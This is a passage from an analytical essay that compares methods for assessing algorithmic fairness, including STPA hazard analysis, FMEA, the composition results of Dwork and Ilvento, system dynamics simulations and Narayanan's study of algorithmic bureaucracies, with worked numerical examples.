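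The interviews support the claim that practitioners' work was "ad hoc" better than the claim that it "only" checked scores and outcomes. Practitioners disagreed about what counted as a social or ethical risk, and one engineer described tests for such risks as "bespoke for every project". But they also read research on similar products and met colleagues from other disciplines to work out who might be harmed, and some managers reviewed how product teams worked. Their work was weakest after a product's release, when they relied on users, journalists or outside auditors to tell them about harm.

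The interviewers also introduced STPA, using a new surgical technique as an example. After about five minutes of explanation and ten of discussion, many practitioners liked its structure and the way it starts from people's values and losses. One ethicist warned that any diagram like STPA's replaces social life with inadequate proxies. Nobody had applied the method to a real product, so the interviews don't establish whether it works.

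*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) reports a harm that arose between organisations. Interviewees in the Dutch public sector described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions. When the people involved eventually met, they discovered that one organisation was interpreting data differently from the organisation that had issued it. Each could have checked its own work and found nothing wrong. Leveson's theory describes this kind of harm, although the people involved found this one in a meeting rather than through a control diagram.

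Delfos and colleagues interviewed twelve professionals from ten organisations and sorted the risks they mentioned into five groups: organisational complexity, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and system complexity. The interviewees didn't mention several ideas central to system safety, including explicit safety constraints, control structures and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues conclude that these ideas deserve more attention. But the interviewers asked broad questions about risk, and the interviewees weren't safety specialists. The interviewees may have overlooked the missing ideas, used other words for them or found them unimportant in practice. The study counts the ideas they mentioned as support for the theory and the ones they left out as a gap in practice, so only an outright contradiction could have counted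 against the theory.

### Different analysts find different hazards

One of the practitioners' main worries about any risk assessment was who would take part. The hiring study provides a rough measure of how much this matters, because two analysts examined each organisation independently before comparing findings.

| Organisation | Found by both | Found by one analyst only | Found by the other only | Total |
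| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| School | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Only 13 of the 29 hazards were found by both analysts. At the manufacturer, one analyst working alone would have found 9 of the 15 hazards, and the other would have found 13. Both already knew the method, and one had led its development, so two newcomers might have agreed even less.

People inside the organisations changed the results again. The analysts thought nobody at the school was responsible for overseeing recruitment, but a manager replied that she oversaw every professorial appointment. The school's managers also pointed out informal personnel arrangements outside the official process, a problem the analysts had missed. The manufacturer's representative confirmed most of the hazards and thought nothing important was missing. However, she had 30 minutes to review 15 hazards, while the school's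 managers had two hours for 14. With more time, she might have made more corrections.

In the welfare study, the participants' jobs influenced what they added to the map. Civil society staff added ways to complain, and municipal staff added the political bodies that oversee the software. The ombudsman's employees added the least. One of them said their work concerned "the human interest" and the systems view was "a completely different way of thinking".

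Two people who follow the same hazard method may still produce different lists. The other two kinds of analysis also depend on people's choices, but analysts who agree on those choices should get the same number. Written tables and diagrams at least let others see and correct an analyst's assumptions, as the school's managers did. Adding more analysts also helps, but costs more.

### When to stop

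A list of hazards has no obvious end, because an analyst can always imagine another context in which an action would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas set a limit on the first list, but it doesn't show when the later ones are complete. A diagram provides some limit, since the analyst can stop once she has examined every control action on it. One practitioner whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed liked the control structure because it helped avoid constantly extending the search. Others found it hard to decide where the diagram itself should end.

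The overlap between analysts suggests another way to decide. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many they catch both times. For hazards, the same reasoning gives

hazards missed by both ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both.

For the manufacturer the estimate is 2 × 6 / 7 = 1.7, and for the school it is 3 × 5 / 6 = 2.5, so the analysts would have missed about two hazards at each organisation. A team could keep adding analysts until the estimate fell below one.

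The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Some hazards are more obvious than others, which makes the estimate too low. The formula also can't account for hazards that nobody on the team can see. The diagram left out the school's informal arrangements, for example, so neither analyst could have found them there.

### Deciding what to fix first

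STPA doesn't rank hazards by how often they occur, partly by design. Delfos and colleagues explain that system safety researchers believe probability estimates tend to omit whatever is hard to quantify, and that fixing such risks matters more than measuring them. A practitioner in the company interviews gave a similar reason for caution, saying they often couldn't tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. But an organisation that can fix only five of 32 problems still has to choose which five to fix.

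FMEA does produce a ranking, but the arithmetic makes it look more precise than the guesses behind it. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. Suppose she gives a wrongful arrest 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for detection, and gives a confusing error message 3, 6 and 5. Both get 90, though few people would consider them equally urgent. If she changes her guess about the likelihood of a wrongful arrest from 2 to 4, its total doubles.

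Fairness Hazard Analysis rates risk in words instead. A rare hazard with high impact is a medium risk, and so is a low-impact hazard built into the process. Broccia and colleagues say they haven't tested whether these ratings are reliable. They proposed a remedy for every hazard, so the ratings didn't determine which ones to address. Some remedies also have bigger drawbacks than others. The manufacturer's representative considered one hazard "super realistic" but rejected its remedy, a standard application form, because she thought it would be too impersonal for a company the size of hers.

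For at least some hazards, an organisation could count cases instead of guessing. The Dutch city could check a random sample of benefit refusals and count how many resulted from out-of-date data. This would be an outcome check, but much better targeted than comparing refusal rates between groups.

### A scenario is not a measured harm

None of these studies was designed to compare what STPA, an attribute check and an outcome check find on the same system, and none followed a system after the analysis to see which predicted harms occurred. They can therefore show that hazard analysis produces plausible causes of harm that people hadn't considered, but not that it finds more real harm than the two checks.

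Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that validation is hard because the analysts are predicting failures that haven't happened yet. Also, if a team identifies a hazard and fixes it, the harm never occurs, so a correct prediction looks the same as a false alarm. Researchers could avoid this by giving analysts the original design of an older system whose harms are already known. The analysts could not have read about the case, which would exclude most fairness researchers from a test on the hospital algorithm.

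Evaluators should also count false alarms and the burden they create, which the number of hazards on a list does not measure. If a team lists 50 hazards and five of them later cause harm, it may still have done well, as long as the other 45 took little work to investigate. But if each one led to a new approval step, the precautions could delay benefits or jobs for the people they were meant to protect.

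### Time and incentives

In the text-to-image study, the lead author took 10 to 12 hours to analyse each stage with either method, so applying STPA to all three stages took 30 to 36 hours, and FMEA took about the same. Those hours exclude gathering the information, for which the team held three 90-minute workshops with artists and interviewed eight industry experts for an hour each. The analysis was also partial, as nobody from the relevant product teams took part. A complete one would take longer, but a few weeks of work is modest compared with the cost of developing a large commercial product.

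The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed were more worried about incentives. Companies reward product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, and one ethics analyst described their own work as something that "can inhibit the bottom line". Ethics staff often lack the authority to make a product team act on their findings. STPA makes this harder because it requires several teams to agree on who controls what. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do such work.

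Many practitioners wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they would try it. This is reasonable, but producing that evidence requires trying the method on real products. Regulation could prompt those first trials. Rismani and colleagues point out that safety engineering became established in the car and medical device industries alongside changes in regulation and in the companies.

A legal requirement could also produce much worthless paperwork. PHASE warns that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design or reassure outsiders. A regulator can fairly easily spot an audit based on random scores, like a few of those in New York, but to notice that an analysis missed a hazard, it would have to understand the system well enough to find the hazard on its own.

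## Can a complex social system be analysed for fairness?

Jatho and colleagues criticise people for treating social impact analysis "as if it were impossible due to its complexity". The only source they cite for this is *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), which doesn't say so. It calls the task "daunting" and then explains how to go about it. Jatho and colleagues name nobody who thinks the analysis is impossible. Still, there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can do it well.

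### What one person can't see

Martin and colleagues describe society as a complex adaptive system, meaning a large number of people and organisations that affect one another and change in response. A small change can have large effects, and effects may take years to appear. Everyone involved has their own "causal theory" of what causes a problem, and each theory is incomplete. A developer who believes that defendants miss court because they are irresponsible will design different software from one who believes they can't get a lift.

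Martin and colleagues conclude that developers should build a shared model of the problem with the people it affects. This works when people overlook different things. For example, a judge knows how she interprets a risk score, and a defendant's sister knows how a week in jail affected his job. But if none of them has noticed a feedback loop, it will be missing from the model.

Martin and colleagues, who use a modelling method called system dynamics (SD), give the best reply to the objection that such analysis is impossible. They quote the modelling literature: "the goal of SD is to model problems, not the whole system". To find out why eligible people lose a disability allowance, an analyst needs to understand the letters, the post and the yearly retraining, but not the entire state.

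An analyst has to decide what to leave out, and many analyses go wrong here. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) warns of several traps in such abstraction. In the "framing trap", as Narayanan explains it, researchers set aside the organisation that uses an algorithm because the remaining problem is clean and mathematical. For example, an analyst who studies only the formula behind a bail score leaves out the judges, and even if she adds them, she still leaves out the defendants' families. Every analysis leaves something out, so no method avoids the trap completely, but an analyst can state what she left out and why.

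### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Mathematics gives a more precise reason for doubt. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that algorithms that are each fair alone can be unfair in combination. In an example adapted from the paper, two colleges use the same admissions rule and every student applies to both. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications, while half of group A is weak and half is strong.

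| Students | Chance at one college | Chance at one or both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, weaker half | 50% | 75% |
| A, stronger half | 100% | 100% |
| A, average | 75% | 87.5% |
| B, everyone | 75% | 93.75% |

Each college gives the two groups the same average chance, but the two colleges together favour B. An auditor who checked one college at a time would find no gap.

Dwork and Ilvento don't find this result very troubling. The gap between the weakest and strongest students shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25. The colleges could restore equality between the groups by giving everyone the same chance, but they would have to ignore what they know about the applicants.

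Their other main example is more worrying. Two advertisers, one offering jobs and one selling household goods, compete for a single space on a web page. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for the job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. The job advertiser bids for a random half of all qualified people. The household advertiser bids only for new mothers, who are its best customers, and always wins. The job advert then reaches 50 men but only 30 women, half of the 60 who aren't new mothers. Yet each advertiser has treated people alike when they are similar for its own purposes.

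In general, if the first advertiser claims a person with probability p and the second bids for that person with probability q, the person sees the second advert with probability

(1 − p) × q.

Two people with the same q but different p therefore have different chances of seeing the job advert. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, some pair of individually fair algorithms will be unfair when combined, whatever rule decides which one wins when both bid.

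They also show how to repair the problem. The platform can first choose an advertiser at random for each person, then let that advertiser decide whether to show its advert. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, the job advert would reach about 25 men and 25 women, including about 10 of the 40 new mothers. However, only about 50 people would see it instead of 80. The repair also requires someone to control how the parts combine. An advertising platform can do this for its adverts, but nobody controls how all the employers, landlords and courts in a city combine.

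### Adaptation and secrecy

The people in a system also react to being measured. If the job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women, it may bid more for all women. Suppose the advert then reaches 50 of the 60 women who aren't new mothers. That equals the number of men it reaches, but it still reaches none of the new mothers. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the advertiser may not be able to detect this gap, because employers often lack data on who has children or may be legally barred from collecting it.

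Officials also adapt to algorithms. Narayanan cites research showing that caseworkers sometimes manipulate the information they enter to get what they consider a just result. Jatho and colleagues accept that controls may work differently over time when doctors and pharmacists have discretion, and argue that a structured analysis helps show where this could happen. An analysis can therefore go out of date, which is a reason to repeat it.

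Secrecy is a separate obstacle that has little to do with complexity. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, companies that sell hiring software have never let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance, although they advertise that it has passed audits for bias. Outsiders can still learn something by running the software. In 2021, Harlan and Schnuck, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested a video-interview tool called Retorio. It gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. But such a test doesn't show what clients do with the scores. Obermeyer's team worked out what was wrong with the hospital algorithm once they had its data, and a law could give other researchers similar access.

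### Disagreement about what is fair

An analyst with complete information would still need a standard of fairness, and people disagree about which one to use. As the COMPAS dispute showed, a score can rarely satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that this conflict seems inescapable because researchers study a single decision in isolation. He proposes reducing both the inequalities that people bring to the decision and the harm to people it goes against.

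In the earlier loan example, 50 of 100 people in group A would default and 20 of 100 in group B. If better-paid work reduced group A's defaults to 20, the same model would satisfy both standards. Until then, the lender still has to choose between them. Green's approach is useful because it makes the choice matter less, but "escape" is too strong a word. The approach also leads to a new disagreement about which inequalities are unjust and who should pay to reduce them.

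Rules about groups can also conflict with rules about individuals. In a case adapted from Dwork and Ilvento, a college must choose 20 students, half of them from group A. Group A has 10 applicants and group B has 50, with the same spread of ability. The college has to accept everyone in A but only one in five in B, so it will reject some applicants from B who are as able as those it accepts from A. Some people would consider the rule justified by past exclusion, and others plainly unfair.

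Some people care less about who gets what than about how they were treated. An applicant who loses her allowance may still have been given a reason for the decision and a chance to object. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that research on fairness inside organisations also examines whether people were given these.

### Analysing one loop at a time

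Jatho and colleagues address complexity in a rough note in their appendix. They write that "the complexity arises from the structure of the system", and that an analyst makes much more progress by working through that structure linearly. She does this by drawing the control loops and asking the same questions about each one.

Whether this escapes the composition problem depends on what the analyst includes in the drawing. In the advertising case, an analyst who examined only the job advertiser would see a working loop in which the advertiser bids, counts the women it reaches and adjusts. The household advertiser's loop works too. The harm arises in the auction, where the two loops interact. If the analyst includes the platform as a controller and "award the space to the highest bidder" as a control action, she can ask when that action is unsafe, and she has a good chance of discovering the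 harm to the new mothers. If she leaves out the auction, studying each loop carefully won't reveal that harm.

Jatho and colleagues limited themselves to the two or three loops they found most interesting in each case study. They also admit that a team can spend a lot of time on competing levels of detail, and can struggle to choose which controllers to study if the problem isn't well defined.

Another limit is that a list of unsafe actions contains no quantities, while fairness is often a matter of degree. The analyst could conclude that the auction may keep the job advert from some women, but not that it reaches 30 women for every 50 men.

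### Simulating the loops

System dynamics, the method Martin and colleagues recommend, does produce quantities. The engineer Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s to explain why factories' orders and stocks swung up and down. Modellers first draw a diagram of what affects what. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same: people who repay loans get better credit scores, which help them to get more loans. A balancing loop counteracts change: people who default get worse scores, can't borrow, and so can't default again. The modellers then turn the diagram into equations and run them forward in time. For example,

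borrowers now = borrowers at the start + new loans − loans repaid − defaults.

Martin and colleagues simulate a lender with two groups of customers over 20 years. People in group A repay with a probability of 0.8 and people in group B with a probability of 0.6. Both groups start with an average credit score of 550. After 10 years, the lender either halves the minimum score for a loan or gives customers with low scores longer to repay. Its profits are almost the same either way. Longer loans improve both groups' scores, B's more than A's, while the lower minimum widens the gap between the groups.

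This example shows well why a lender should look beyond profit, but it supports less than Martin and colleagues suggest. They blame the lower minimum for the wider gap. Yet they also report that the scores follow nearly the same paths with no change in policy, so the gap would have widened anyway.

The benefit of longer loans may also owe a lot to the equations. In the model, the number of people who finish repaying each year is

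borrowers × probability of repaying / length of the loan.

With 1,000 borrowers, a 0.6 probability of repaying and five-year loans, 120 people finish repaying each year. If defaults follow the same pattern, 80 people default each year, and doubling the length of the loan halves that to 40. But the model assumes that the probability of repaying stays the same, while a real ten-year loan costs more in interest and leaves more time for the borrower to lose her job. The model also leaves out what happens after a default, such as the borrower turning to a more expensive lender.

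Martin and colleagues present the model as a deliberate simplification, and its openness is an advantage. Anyone can see these assumptions and change them.

### Can a model of society be wrong?

A model is of little use if no evidence could contradict it. To test the lending simulation, a lender could offer longer loans to a random half of its low-scoring applicants and compare the two halves after a few years. In a similar test, Kentucky's bail records showed that release rates rose far less than the design of the bail reform implied.

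Loop diagrams without numbers are much harder to test. Lam uses them in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* to analyse affirmative action in the United States. In one loop, success brings a group more resources, which lead to more success. In another, a disadvantaged group comes to depend on affirmative action and focuses less on improving its qualifications. Lam concludes that affirmative action reduces disparities in the short term but may increase them in the long term, and that policymakers should use it only as a temporary measure, if at all.

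The arrows in Lam's diagram can't establish this. Another modeller could add a loop in which admission to a good college leads to a better job, and then to better schools for the next generation. Suppose the gap in qualifications is 20 points, the dependence loop widens it by 5% a year and the opportunity loop narrows it by 2%. After ten years, the gap is

20 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 27 points.

If the two percentages are the other way round, it is

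20 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 15 points.

The diagram is the same in both cases, so only measurements could show which result is right. Lam neither runs a simulation nor fits the loops to data. He points out that Asian Americans have higher median incomes than white Americans without having benefited from affirmative action. But he concedes that this may reflect which people emigrate from Asia, so the comparison doesn't show that the dependence loop exists.

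The hazards in Jatho and colleagues' analysis are hard to refute for a different reason: they are claims about what could happen, so years without an accident don't disprove them. Evidence can contradict the assumptions behind them, as when Bamboo Health's documents showed that paying in cash doesn't affect a patient's score. Jatho and colleagues also suggest that their method could have revealed, early in the hospital algorithm's development, the need to check it for racial disparities. That may be true, but they already knew about the disparities when they did their analysis.

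### Measuring each stage

Another approach is to break a system into stages and measure each one, which revealed a good deal in Barcelona. For a process with a fixed order, this solves the composition problem. Suppose women advance at 0.9 times the men's rate at each of three stages of hiring. Every stage is above the 0.80 warning mark, but overall

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

If the analyst measures each stage's ratio among the people who reached that stage, the product of these ratios equals the overall ratio. She can then see that the whole process falls below the threshold and how much each stage contributes.

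Baumann studies software in a similar way, examining different types of bias in isolation and classifying the feedback loops that amplify them. Isolating a bias makes its effect easier to see, but can't by itself show what happens when several biases interact.

Some systems have no stages whose effects can be multiplied. Ferrara gives the example of software that recommends routes through a city. It may improve traffic overall and still ruin the shops in one neighbourhood by sending every pedestrian down another street. An auditor who checked whether each pedestrian got a good route would miss this harm, because the shopkeepers don't use the software. Ferrara argues that fairness in such networks is an emergent property, and that analysts have to study the connections as well as the individual predictions.

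### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan thinks much of the debate asks the wrong question. He argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is effectively a category error, meaning a question that makes sense only for a different kind of thing, such as how much the number seven weighs. The question may be about the algorithm's statistics, in which case we learn little from the answer about what happens to people. It may also be about the whole decision-making process, which nobody can judge by looking at the algorithm.

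He would instead study "algorithmic bureaucracies", which are public or private organisations in which senior people set goals, software carries out some of the policy, and staff deal with individual cases. He would use the tools of social science, including experiments, surveys and cost-benefit analysis. Stevenson and Mayson, for example, used a survey to reach a finding that comparing error rates between racial groups could not have produced. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm, and that no existing risk score can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention.

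This approach also lets researchers compare software with other uses of the money. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help. Suppose an agency can afford 1,000 grants, of which 600 would reach people in serious need. If it spends a tenth of its budget on a prediction model, it can afford only 900 grants. The model then has to raise the share of grants that reach people in serious need from 60% to 67% to help the same 600 people.

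Narayanan's proposal is more an agenda than a method, and he doesn't explain how to combine such studies into a verdict on a whole organisation. His claim about a category error also goes too far, because a score that adds points for belonging to a minority is discriminatory on its own. He accepts that fairness metrics can serve as diagnostics, which they couldn't if they measured nothing relevant. His argument is stronger against treating a good result on these metrics as proof that a system is fair. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object to a court that jails defendants for crimes they haven't committed yet.

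### Whose losses count

All of these methods require somebody to decide which harms matter. Jatho and colleagues describe the losses in their analysis as "stakeholder-defined", but their own team drew up the lists, and the team for the drug-scoring case included no patients. A patient with chronic pain might put untreated pain first, while a father whose son died after taking stolen pills might want fewer pills in circulation, even if some patients suffer. An analyst using STPA can list both losses as unacceptable, but the method has no rule for choosing between them when a policy can't prevent both.

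In *Urban Dynamics*, Forrester applied his method to the growth and decline of cities. According to Martin and colleagues, critics objected that the model reflected the views of Forrester and his collaborators and neglected those of people who had lived in such cities. Modellers responded by developing ways to build models in groups.

In the version Martin and colleagues favour, participants begin by drawing the trend they want and the trend they fear, which can expose disagreements early. In the lending case, a bank might want average credit scores to rise. Its customers might care more about whether they can pay their bills, or might point out that average scores could rise because fewer people get loans.

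But somebody still has to decide whom to invite, and people from the same community may want different things. Martin and colleagues acknowledge they haven't worked out how a company with customers worldwide could use the method. They also warn that a precise model of a vulnerable group could help someone exploit that group.

Narayanan would leave questions of value to democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections. His example is Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in the chosen areas, although Amazon said it had considered only efficiency and cost. Researchers can measure the gap, but Narayanan thinks the public should decide how far a shop should go to make up for centuries of racial inequality.

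He draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract, but discover them by choosing between actual policies. This suggests that analysts can help by estimating the results of specific policies. Suppose the benefits office could send its letters to applicants who score at least 85, instead of at least 70. An analyst might estimate that the number of eligible people who lose the allowance would fall from 400 to 150, and that the office would make 150 more wrong payments. Legislators could choose between those two results without first agreeing on how much accuracy matters in general.

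Deciding what is fair through politics has its own weaknesses. Defendants and benefit claimants are often few and unpopular, so they can easily lose a vote, which is one reason discrimination law exists. The public may also never hear that there is a choice to make. Narayanan reports that algorithms for allocating donated organs have prioritised total benefit over other moral considerations, such as whether some patients deserve an organ more, apparently without much public awareness. Someone has to find such choices in the software before voters can discuss them.

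### The case for simple metrics

Narayanan, who spent years in the field before becoming disillusioned with it, explains why measures such as a single ratio became popular. Some of his reasons are also good arguments for using these measures, crude as they can look. Researchers can calculate them without first modelling an organisation. Bias is also easier to measure in one central piece of software than in the separate judgements of thousands of managers. The public also understands a racial gap in error rates more readily than a missing right of appeal.

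Measures of bias have also helped bring about some reforms. Narayanan's examples include Facebook's changes to how it targets adverts and Amazon's decision to scrap CV-ranking software that was biased by gender. A British police force changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He stresses that such cases are few and that none would have happened without public scrutiny or legal pressure. He also thinks sellers of hiring software have used bias audits as publicity while avoiding questions about whether their products work.

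These criticisms are fair, but neither Narayanan nor Jatho and colleagues offer a comparable list of software that changed because somebody modelled the whole system around it. Simple metrics can also show where a fuller analysis is worth the effort. A job advertiser that reaches 30 women for every 50 men has a reason to investigate the auction. If it only raises its bids for women until the numbers match, new mothers still won't see the advert.
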